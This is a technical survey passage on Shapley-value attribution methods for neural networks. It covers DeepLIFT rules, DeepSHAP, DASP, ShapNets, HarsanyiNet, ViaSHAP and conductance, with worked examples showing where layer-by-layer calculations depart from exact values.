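Chen and colleagues, in their work on series of models, describe both rules as approximations that group a unit's inputs. The rules treat each group as a player and divide its exact Shapley value among its members in proportion to their contributions to z.

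Rescale puts all the inputs in one group. That group receives the entire payoff, which is then divided proportionally among the inputs. RevealCancel uses two groups, one for each sign. If every input had its own group, the result would be exact for that unit, but K groups form 2ᴷ coalitions, so the computation grows exponentially with K.

In the table, RevealCancel is exact for h₂ because each group has only one member. In h₁, both inputs belong to the positive group, so x₁ receives twice as much as x₂. But their exact values are equal, because the unit is active only when both are present.

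The rules can differ greatly for an inactive unit. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, give the example of a ReLU unit with a bias of −1 whose three inputs contribute −1, 4 and −3 to the weighted sum. The sum is −1 when all three are present and −1 when none is, so the unit is off in both cases:

| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
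| Contribution to the sum | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| Rescale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | −0.375 | 1.5 | −1.125 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.167 | 1.333 | −1.167 |

The exact Shapley values are not zero because some coalitions, such as the second input alone, turn the unit on. Rescale uses only the two end points, where the output is 0, so it assigns zero to every input.

Scores closer to the Shapley values are not always better, as two experiments by Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate. In the first, they used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels to erase from a handwritten digit so that the network would classify it as a different digit. RevealCancel did this better than Rescale and the gradient-based methods.

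The second experiment used simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained the binding patterns of two proteins. Rescale, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input occasionally gave one of the patterns no positive credit, although both were necessary. Using RevealCancel in the final dense layer corrected this. In the earlier convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, RevealCancel made the scores noisier. The researchers suspected that small inputs to inactive detectors were mostly noise, which Rescale suppresses. They therefore preferred Rescale for the convolutional layers and RevealCancel for the dense layer.

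They also recommend explaining the number entering a final sigmoid function instead of the resulting probability. Suppose this number is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At the input (50, 0), the probability is almost 1 and x₁ receives a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, so each input receives 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved although its contribution to the sum has doubled.

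### DeepSHAP and Generalized DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee based DeepSHAP on DeepLIFT but replaced its hand-designed rules with Shapley values for the network's components. These values are quick to calculate for linear functions, activation functions with one input, and the maximum of several inputs.

This matters for the maximum. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group wins a dollar for each correct answer by its best member. Either of the first two men could earn the group four dollars alone, so they split that amount equally, and the first man also receives the fifth dollar. The Shapley values are therefore $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, and the most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the scores from DeepLIFT or LIME.

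For an activation function with a single input, the Shapley value reduces to the Rescale rule. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross therefore treat DeepSHAP with a zero baseline as equivalent to Rescale in their experiments in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019).

The name DeepSHAP refers to two different ways of choosing the baseline. Lundberg and Lee originally used the average input as a single baseline. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes the version in the widely used shap software, which runs one backward pass for each of many baselines and averages the resulting scores. Only the second version corresponds to marginal removal when the network is nonlinear.

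Generalized DeepSHAP, from Chen and colleagues, also averages over many baselines. It extends the method to a series of models, where each model's output is the next one's input. Each stage can be a layer, a whole network, a set of decision trees or a linear model.

For one baseline, let Δⱼ be the difference in output j of some stage. Let Cᵢⱼ be the part of Δⱼ that a suitable method attributes to input i of the same stage. This method can be Rescale for a network, an exact algorithm for trees, or the weights of a linear model. It must satisfy efficiency, so that Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Δⱼ. If Rⱼ is the score that output j has received from the stages above, the score of input i is

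Rᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × Rⱼ / Δⱼ.

If Δⱼ is zero, the method sets the ratio Rⱼ/Δⱼ to zero. The calculation starts at the final output, whose score is f(x) − f(x′), and works backwards through the layers until it reaches the features.

The scores at every stage have the same total. Adding up the scores of all inputs to a stage gives

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Rⱼ / Δⱼ) × Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (Rⱼ / Δⱼ) × Δⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

The result also holds when Δⱼ = 0, because an output with the same value in both runs is a null player in the stage above and already has a score of zero. The scores at every stage therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′). In the example network, the final score is 2, the two hidden units receive 1 each, and the features receive 2.67 and −0.67.

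### Why exact values for each layer are not enough

The proof guarantees the total but not the division. One might expect the division to be correct if every layer used exact Shapley values, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general. A small change to the example network shows why. Let the output be min(h₁, h₂) instead of h₁ + h₂, with the same input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0):

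| Features present | h₁ | h₂ | min(h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is positive only when both features are present, so the Shapley values of the whole network are (½, ½).

The layer-by-layer calculation begins with a game between the hidden units, whose activations are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The output is 1 only if both units are present, so each receives ½. The exact values of the features are (½, ½) for h₁ and (1½, −½) for h₂, as in the original network. Each unit has a difference of 1 and a score of ½, so its features' values are multiplied by ½:

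½ × (½, ½) + ½ × (1½, −½) = (1, 0).

Every step uses exact Shapley values and the total is correct, but x₂ loses all its credit. The error comes from the coalition containing only x₁, where h₂ rises to 2 and x₁ gets credit for this in the game for h₂. The calculation turns half of that credit into credit for the output, although the output is still 0 because h₁ is off. In the game between the hidden units, h₂ takes only the values 0 and 1, so the case in which h₂ is 2 and h₁ is 0 never occurs.

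Combining the layers is exact if all later layers are linear. Each unit then affects the output at a fixed rate, regardless of the other units' values, so the linearity axiom allows its features' Shapley values to be multiplied by that rate. This is why the exact values for h₁ and h₂ could be added in the original network. Chen and colleagues also show that Generalized DeepSHAP is exact when every stage is linear. This assumes that no intermediate difference is zero. If h = x₁ − x₂ and both features change from 0 to 1, then Δh = 0 and the recursion gives both features zero attribution, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1.

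Another weakness is that two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. For example, a ReLU network can compute min(h₁, h₂) either as h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) or as h₂ − ReLU(h₂ − h₁). At (2, 1), both hidden units equal 1, so the extra ReLU's input is 0, as it is at the baseline, and that ReLU passes no credit down. The first version therefore gives all the credit to h₁, and Rescale produces (0.67, 0.33). The second gives it all to h₂ and produces (2, −1). The scores differ here only because h₁ and h₂ are equal, but Ancona and colleagues note that DeepLIFT can in general violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Shapley values of the whole network always satisfy it because they depend only on the outputs.

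### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is older than DeepLIFT, starts with f(x) itself instead of a difference and divides each unit's score in proportion to the terms of its weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee describe it as DeepLIFT with every unit's baseline activation set to zero. Real inputs may not be able to produce these zeros, so a bias can absorb part of the total. In the example network, the basic rule gives (4, 0) to the features and −2 to the bias of h₁. Li and Cui derived a similar rule from an approximate formula for the Shapley values of a ReLU unit, but called it a "crude approximation" for deep networks because it assumes that units are independent. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the αβ rules, a family of LRP rules that weight positive and negative contributions differently, from a game in which two players choose routes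 backwards through the network. This game has no coalitions of features, so it does not turn the LRP scores into Shapley values.

### Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation

Ancona and colleagues avoid the chain rule by working forwards. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), estimates the network's average output for random coalitions without running each coalition separately. It relies on the fact that every coalition size has equal weight in the Shapley value. With N features,

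φᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ E[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and S is a random coalition of k features other than i.

In the first layer, each coalition produces a different weighted sum. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the individual terms wᵢxᵢ, the sum of k randomly chosen terms has mean kμ and variance kσ²(N − k)/(N − 1). DASP treats this sum as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the network. It needs the variance too because applying a nonlinear function to the average input doesn't generally give the average output. For example, if a ReLU's input has mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is about 0.40, whereas ReLU(0) is 0. The final mean estimates the average output for coalitions of size k. DASP calculates this mean with and without feature i, and averages the differences over the coalition sizes.

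Testing every size for every feature requires on the order of N² network evaluations, or about 615,000 for an image with 784 pixels. Testing only K evenly spaced sizes reduces this to the order of KN. Each evaluation takes about twice as long as usual because it handles both means and variances.

The researchers tested DASP on three networks:

- The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. This was small enough to calculate exact Shapley values for 100 test examples, with 262,144 evaluations for each.
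- The second classified the simulated DNA sequences from the DeepLIFT experiments. The reference values came from about 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 sequences.
- The third recognised handwritten digits. Sampling the reference values for 50 images took six million evaluations and about four hours.

On all three, DASP was closer to the reference values than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one feature at a time. Sampling became more accurate than DASP only with many more evaluations. For the DNA sequences, the best backward method was the combination Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer.

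This is the most direct evidence of how well the backward methods approximate Shapley values, because it compares the scores themselves. But DASP has its own sources of error. It assumes that activations are normally distributed and independent within a layer, although units often respond to the same features. Unlike sampling, it does not approach the exact values with more computation.

### Speed and accuracy of Generalized DeepSHAP

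Chen and colleagues accept that Generalized DeepSHAP is biased, meaning that its errors would remain even with unlimited baselines. They argue that its speed makes up for this. They compared it with model-agnostic methods by replacing the features with the highest or lowest scores and measuring how the output changed:

| Task | Speed | Results of replacing features |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten zeros with a convolutional network followed by decision trees | About 10 times faster than the other methods | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
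| Predicting credit risk from three linked models | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about 10 times faster than LIME | Similar to the best methods, much better than LIME |
| Explaining the loss of a mortality model | About 100 times faster than IME, KernelSHAP and LIME | Best for negative scores, close to the best for positive ones |

These tests show that the scores identify features that matter to the output, but not that the scores are close to the Shapley values, because two methods can rank the same features highest and still give them different amounts of credit.

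The credit example also shows a practical advantage of working in stages. A bank's model used a fraud score and a credit score, which the researchers imagined as coming from two other companies. The bank can calculate each score's contribution and send it to the company that produced the score, which then divides it among its own features. The companies have to agree on a set of baselines, but none has to reveal its model. KernelSHAP and IME would need to run all three models together.

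In the mortality example, the researchers explained the model's loss by treating the loss function as one more stage. They converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data to see whether the scores would reveal the error. Among people who had died, weight contributed unusually large amounts to the loss, which revealed the error. The error was not clearly visible among survivors because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality, so the inflated weights only made its correct predictions more confident.

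Chen and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging and for finding scientific hypotheses to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using either methods with stronger guarantees, run to completion, or models that people can understand directly.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that this is mainly because the methods use different baselines. Suppose a feature averages 2 and increases the output by its own value. When the feature equals 2, a method with a baseline of zero scores it 2, while a method that uses the average as its baseline scores it 0. The feature can therefore appear at opposite ends of the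 two methods' rankings.

To test this, Koenen and Wright generated data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, one for each of 12 features, plus noise. They trained networks on these data 200 times for each setting and measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with the true effects. Shifting the scores by a constant or changing their scale does not affect the correlation, so this measure removes much of the influence of the baseline.

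When numerical features were standardised and each category had its own input, most methods agreed closely with the true effects. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did well for linear and nonlinear effects, and DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was especially accurate for binary and categorical features. Basic LRP did less well for nonlinear effects. Plain gradients were unsuitable because they measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed.

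The results differed when the task was to identify which 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome. Plain gradients did very well for linear and categorical effects, which are the same or similar for every example. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was best for nonlinear effects with plenty of training data. DeepLIFT with the average input as its only baseline did clearly worse than DeepSHAP, although the two had been almost equal in the earlier test.

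These simulations support the argument about baselines, but they did not include feature interactions or correlated features. When the true effects add up, the only sensible way to divide credit is to give each feature its own effect. The min(h₁, h₂) example shows that propagation can fail when features have to act together, so the agreement in these tests may not hold for more complex data.

Attribution methods can disagree because of interactions between features, even when they all use the same baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a network's output into the effects of single features and the joint effects of groups. Suppose a network's score for "study room" is 3 if a book is present, plus 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 and a third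 of the joint effect, or about 3.67. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9, although the full output is 5.

Deng and colleagues propose that an attribution method should assign the effect of a single feature entirely to that feature, and divide each joint effect completely among only the features involved. They found that the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and Rescale all meet these requirements. The three methods do not always agree, because the requirements do not specify each feature's share of a joint effect.

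### Newer tests against known answers

*XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on hand-built networks whose behaviour is known in advance. In one type of network, two features conflict and push the gradients of the hidden units to zero. Gradient-based methods scored both features zero, as Rescale does for the inactive unit described by Li and Cui. Shapley value sampling was among the best methods here, because some coalitions contain only one of the conflicting features. The problem was less severe in trained networks, so the hand-built examples probably exaggerate how often it matters in practice.

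*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for some networks that are too large to check every coalition. The algorithm passes upper and lower limits forwards through the layers for a whole set of coalitions at once. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the set into coalitions with and without a chosen feature. The limits approach the exact values as the sets become smaller. The algorithm can stop early because a ReLU network is often linear over a large set of coalitions, where the limits meet without further splitting.

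For one network that recognises handwritten digits, they divided an image into 64 squares and calculated the exact values in 34 seconds, although the squares form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. On tabular data, they obtained exact values for up to 25 features. They also found limits within 10% of the network's output for a dataset with 60 features, but failed to find useful limits for three datasets with fewer features. The difficulty therefore depends on the network and the data as well as the number of features.

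They used the exact values to compare sampling methods, and found that LeverageSHAP, a newer method that chooses coalitions more efficiently, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The same values could show how far Rescale and RevealCancel are from the Shapley values on networks of this size, including those whose features interact.

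## Networks built to output Shapley values at every layer

The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues finds exact Shapley values for some trained networks, but for others its bounds stay too wide to be useful. An alternative is to design a network so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang and colleagues introduced ShapNets, in which the values passed from one layer to the next are Shapley values. A ShapNet produces a prediction and its explanation in the same forward pass.

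### The Shapley transform

An ordinary layer turns its inputs into a list of outputs. The Shapley transform replaces each output with the inputs' Shapley values for that output, using a single baseline for absent features. This gives a table with one row per input feature and one column per output. For images, each pixel has one row, and its colour values are present or absent together.

The first layer of the example network has the outputs h₁ and h₂. At the input (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), its Shapley transform is:

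| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

By efficiency, each column adds up to the change in that output from the baseline.

With many features, even one such table would take too long to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore build the transform from Shapley modules. Each module contains a small neural network that takes only a few features as input, usually two to four, and the module calculates their Shapley values by running the network on every coalition. All other features receive zero from that module. A module with two features has four coalitions, so it runs its network four times. This is why the ShapNets in the experiments needed roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters.

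### The shallow version

A shallow ShapNet has one layer of modules, for example one module for every pair of features. It adds up each feature's scores from all the modules, then adds these totals to get the prediction.

These scores are the exact Shapley values of the whole network. The prediction is the sum of the module functions plus a constant, and each module computes its own Shapley values exactly. Because Shapley values are linear, adding them across modules gives the values for the network.

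A shallow ShapNet cannot represent an interaction among more features than a single module takes as input. If each module takes two features, the network cannot compute x₁x₂x₃. Covering every pair also takes a lot of computation when there are many features, since 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs.

### The deep version

A deep ShapNet applies several Shapley transforms in a row. Each one takes the previous table as input, treats its rows as players, and replaces absent rows with zeros. The prediction is the sum of the last table.

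Each layer can pair the features differently, so that information from every feature eventually reaches every other one. With 16 features, this takes four layers of eight modules, or 32 modules, whereas a shallow network with one module for every pair needs 120.

Wang and colleagues prove two properties of the final scores. The scores add up to the prediction, because the network computes the prediction by adding them. A feature at its baseline value receives a score of zero. Its row is zero after the first transform, and because zero is the baseline for the second transform, the row stays zero through all later layers.

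These properties do not determine how the features that are present share the credit. Consider again the network with output min(h₁, h₂). The second transform starts from the table above, adds up the rows that are present and takes the smaller total:

| Rows present | Totals for h₁ and h₂ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ alone | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| x₂ alone | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
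| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

The resulting scores are

φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−0.5)) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (−0.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.

The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), so, as in the backward calculation, computing each step exactly does not give an exact result. The error occurs because deleting x₂'s row is different from removing x₂ from the input. Deleting the row leaves x₁'s average contributions, 0.5 and 1.5, whereas removing x₂ gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and therefore an output of 0. The network thus gives x₂ a score of zero even though setting x₂ to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0.

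### What "layer-wise explanation" means here

Every layer of a ShapNet keeps a row for each original input feature, whereas scores for hidden units credit the units themselves. In the table for the first layer, the row for x₁ describes how much x₁ contributed to h₁ and h₂, not how much either unit contributed to the prediction. Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast with layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores inside the network do not correspond to particular input features.

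Also, only the last table divides up the final prediction, because the layers after an earlier table can still change how the features' contributions combine.

Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) write in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* that ShapNet achieves layer-wise attribution but "lacks model-wise feature attribution". Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeat the distinction in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, which Zhu and Xiong also co-wrote. The criticism is too broad, because both the shallow and deep versions of ShapNet give scores for the whole model, though the deep version's scores only approximate the Shapley values that the shallow version computes exactly.

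### Accuracy in the 2021 experiments

Wang and colleagues compared deep ShapNets with convolutional networks that had the same number of layers, channels and parameters, and with the best published models of the time:

| Dataset | Deep ShapNet | Comparable convolutional network | Best model in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.9950 | 0.9917 | 0.9984 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.9195 | 0.9168 | 0.9691 |
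| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.8206 | 0.7996 | 0.9970 |

The ShapNets did slightly better than the comparable networks, possibly because they used more computation. On photographs they were far behind the best model.

The tests on tabular data provide little evidence about whether ShapNets can learn complex interactions. A generalised additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature and so has no interactions, was more accurate than both ShapNets on two real datasets. The synthetic data came from a formula that included the product of 16 features, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The magnitude of that product never exceeds about 0.000015, and the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a model could ignore the interaction without becoming noticeably less accurate.

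### Distance from the exact values

The researchers then compared the ShapNets' own scores with the Shapley values of the same networks, and did the same for DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They divided the total absolute error by the number of features and by the sum of the Shapley values:

| Network and data | Its own scores | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples | KernelSHAP, default sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
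| Shallow, synthetic | < 0.000001 | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Shallow, yeast proteins | < 0.000001 | 0.516 | 0.0132 | 0 |
| Shallow, breast cancer | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.0224 | 0.0019 |
| Deep, synthetic | 0.0050 | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Deep, yeast proteins | 0.0504 | 0.307 | 0.0147 | 0 |
| Deep, breast cancer | 0.0167 | 0.120 | 0.0369 | 0.0041 |

For the deep networks, KernelSHAP with default sampling was closer to the reference values than the networks' own scores on all three datasets. Even with 77 samples, it was closer on the yeast data and marginally closer on the synthetic data. The yeast data have only eight features, so the default setting can cover all 256 coalitions. For the breast cancer data, which have 30 features, the reference values themselves came from KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples. This probably explains why the shallow network appears to have a small error there,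 even though its scores are provably exact.

The averages may also understate the size of the errors, because positive and negative errors can cancel. Errors can be negative under this measure because the sum of the Shapley values can be negative. For untrained deep networks, the average error was 0.0000013 but the standard deviation was 0.73, which is impossible unless some errors were negative.

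The main advantage of the deep version is speed. A deep ShapNet with 16 features produced its own explanations in less than half the time DeepSHAP took to explain it, and about 29 times faster than KernelSHAP with default sampling. But DeepSHAP explained an ordinary network with as many parameters more than twice as fast as the ShapNet produced its own explanations, so someone who is free to choose the model won't necessarily save time with a ShapNet.

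### Pruning and explanation penalties

Once a feature's row reaches zero, it stays at zero, so a module whose inputs are all zero can be skipped. Wang and colleagues extend this to rows close to zero. This pruning depends on the input, whereas removing entire layers from a language model applies to every input.

On MNIST, most of the values in the tables could be removed, smallest first, with almost no loss of accuracy. Pruning an early layer reduced accuracy at least as much as pruning a later one, because a pixel removed early is also absent from all later layers. Measuring the actual savings in computation was left to future work.

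Since the scores are part of the network, training can also control them directly. Wang and colleagues added one of two penalties to the training loss:

- **The ℓ₁ penalty** is the sum of the scores' absolute values. It encourages the network to rely on few features.
- **The ℓ∞ penalty** is the largest absolute score. It spreads importance more evenly, which could help if an attacker might tamper with a single sensor.

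On the breast cancer data, the ℓ₁ penalty raised the sparsity of the scores from 0.209 to 0.841, while accuracy stayed at 0.960. The penalty had almost no effect on sparsity on the yeast data. The ℓ∞ penalty made the scores more even on both datasets and changed accuracy by no more than 0.005.

A low score in a deep ShapNet does not guarantee that a feature has little influence, as the min(h₁, h₂) example shows. A penalty on the scores could therefore lower a feature's score without reducing the network's dependence on that feature. In tests on MNIST, however, networks trained with these penalties were often less sensitive to the removal of pixels, which is some evidence that the penalties affect the model's behaviour.

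### Later self-explaining networks

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, obtained exact Shapley values from a deep network by restricting what its hidden units can represent. Each unit depends on a certain set of features, and its activation is zero if any of them is absent. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units in all layers. Because a unit contributes only when its whole set is present, the features in the set share its contribution equally:

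φᵢ = Σ wᵤzᵤ / |Rᵤ|,

where the sum runs over the units u whose set Rᵤ contains feature i, zᵤ is the unit's activation and wᵤ is its weight in the prediction. Credit goes straight from each unit to the features, so the errors of a layer-by-layer calculation do not arise.

The unit h₂ from the example network would break the rule, because it is active when x₁ is present without x₂. A HarsanyiNet can reproduce its four payoffs with two units, one that depends only on x₁ and contributes 2, and one that depends on both features and contributes −1. This gives the exact Shapley values, 2 − ½ = 1½ for x₁ and −½ for x₂.

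On CIFAR-10, the HarsanyiNet reached 89.34% accuracy, compared with 73.51% for a deep ShapNet and 20.48% for a shallow one. Random guessing gives 10%. Wang and colleagues had reported 82.06% for the deep ShapNet, well above the result that Chen, Lou and colleagues obtained, even though the latter used the published code and kept the best of ten runs. On three tabular datasets, the HarsanyiNet and the deep ShapNet were almost equally accurate. The HarsanyiNet's scores matched the exact values on all five datasets, whereas the deep ShapNet's did not. For images, however, the HarsanyiNet's players are locations in the output of an initial convolutional layer, so its exact scores apply to those locations rather than to individual pixels.

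Sun and colleagues' SASANet needs no baseline because it accepts any subset of the features as input. One part adds features in a random order and learns how much each changes the prediction. Another part learns the average of these changes over many orders, and the sum of the averages is the final prediction. The network also learns to predict the average outcome for examples that share the features present, which amounts to conditional removal. In tests on four tabular datasets, its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. SASANet's scores were much closer to its own Shapley values than KernelSHAP's were. But KernelSHAP fills in absent features with replacement values, so part of the gap probably comes from using a different payoff function.

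Both designs need a special architecture. ViaSHAP, from Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, works with ordinary ones. The network outputs a score φᵢ(x) for each feature, and their sum is the prediction f(x). During training, the method draws random coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights and adds a penalty based on

[f(x_S, x′_R) − f(x′) − Σ φᵢ(x)]²,

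where the sum runs over the features in S. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the scores are exact if training finds the best possible solution for this penalty, which real training does not guarantee. The penalty may also discourage interactions, since even exact Shapley values leave some error when features interact.

The best version of ViaSHAP performed about as well as leading tree-based methods on 25 tabular datasets. It used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Versions built from standard layers did worse. Alkhatib and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the classifiers' scores identified influential parts of the image better than FastSHAP's did.

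*Variational Shapley Network* (Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues, 2024) also computes the scores in one forward pass, but it learns the baseline values and estimates the uncertainty of each score.

### Larger models

The methods tested on larger models add an explainer to a trained network. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) attaches a small side network to a transformer whose parameters stay fixed, so the transformer's predictions do not change. The side network learns to estimate Shapley values from the transformer's activations. The largest model tested was an image classifier with 303 million parameters, and its explainer had 8.24 million trainable parameters. Unlike in a ShapNet, the prediction does not depend on the estimated Shapley values, so a correct prediction can come with a poor explanation.

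In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a separate explainer, Seq2SHAP, to models with up to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The aim was to detect answers based on expectations instead of the picture, such as "yellow" for a banana that is visibly another colour. The players are pieces of the question and regions of the image. The payoff measures how much closer a coalition of players moves the answer to the one the model would give from the text alone.

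Seq2SHAP was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. It learns from KernelSHAP estimates based on a limited number of coalitions, so its scores are also approximate. Like Wang and colleagues in 2021, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used the scores as a penalty during training, in this case to discourage reliance on the text alone. Fine-tuning with this penalty raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across eight models with at least two billion parameters each.

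## Attributing a prediction to the units of a hidden layer

Conductance attributes a prediction to hidden units by measuring how much of an Integrated Gradients attribution flows through each one. The methods described so far attribute the prediction to input features, even when their calculations run through hidden layers.

### Conductance

Integrated Gradients uses the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. For a hidden layer with units h₁, h₂ and so on, the chain rule splits this derivative into one term per unit:

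∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ).

Each term multiplies the feature's effect on one unit by that unit's effect on the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues put a single term into the Integrated Gradients formula to get the conductance of unit j for feature i:

Cond(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

where α again marks the position on the line from the baseline to the input. The results form a table with one row per feature and one column per unit.

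In the example network, unit h₂ is active along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and h₁ only on the last third. The output is h₁ + h₂, so ∂f/∂hⱼ is 1 for both units. Feature x₁ moves by 2, so its conductance is 2 × ⅓ = 0.67 through h₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 through h₂. Feature x₂ moves by 1 and lowers h₂, so its conductances are ⅓ and −1:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
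| x₁ | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| x₂ | 0.33 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Total for the unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a table of conductances with a row for each input feature and a column for each hidden unit, each row sums to the feature's Integrated Gradients score and each column sums to the unit's total conductance, which is its importance for this prediction.

If all the information passes through a layer, the conductance scores of its units add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the Integrated Gradients scores of the inputs do. Every such layer has the same total, so we cannot use the total to tell whether one layer matters more than another. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, part of the total can bypass a layer, and the scores of its units need not add up to f(x) − f(x′).

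### A faster formula

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute and limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Their formula requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every feature. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these derivatives are unnecessary if one wants only the totals for the units. As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding up the effects of all features on a unit gives the rate at which the unit itself changes:

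Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = dhⱼ/dα.

The total conductance of unit j is therefore

Cond(j) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα.

They call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. In practice, a computer divides the line into n equal steps, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ as the point after k steps, and calculates

Cond(j) ≈ Σₖ ∂f/∂hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

At each point, one forward pass gives the activations of all units in the layer, and one backward pass gives their gradients. With three steps in the example network, h₁ takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, and h₂ takes the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The gradients are all 1, so both sums equal 1.

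Captum's software guide *Layer Attribution* describes an implementation that uses 50 points by default. The implementation can also return the difference between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′), which helps detect a poor approximation.

Like Integrated Gradients, conductance depends on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is min(h₁, h₂) instead of h₁ + h₂. Along the line, h₁ is smaller than h₂ until both reach 1 at the end, so only changes in h₁ affect the output. Unit h₁ therefore has a conductance of 1 and h₂ has a conductance of 0, although each has a Shapley value of ½ in the game between the two units. Resetting h₂ to its baseline value of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so a unit with zero conductance can still be necessary for the prediction.

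### Simpler measures

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler measures:

- **Activation** is the unit's value at the input.
- **Gradient times activation** multiplies that value by the output's derivative with respect to the unit.
- **Internal influence**, which Leino and others proposed in 2018, averages this derivative along the line from the baseline, but does not multiply it by the change in the unit.

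In the example network, all three give each unit a score of 1, the same as conductance. The following cases, mostly adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, show how they can differ. Each layer has a single unit h, which should receive the entire change in the output, and the baseline is x = 0:

| Measure | Unit and output | Input | Change in output | Measure's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | h = ReLU(x), f = −h | 1 | −1 | 1 |
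| Gradient times activation | h = 2x, f = min(h, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | h = x, f = ReLU(h − 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Internal influence | h = −x, f = h | 1 | −1 | 1 |

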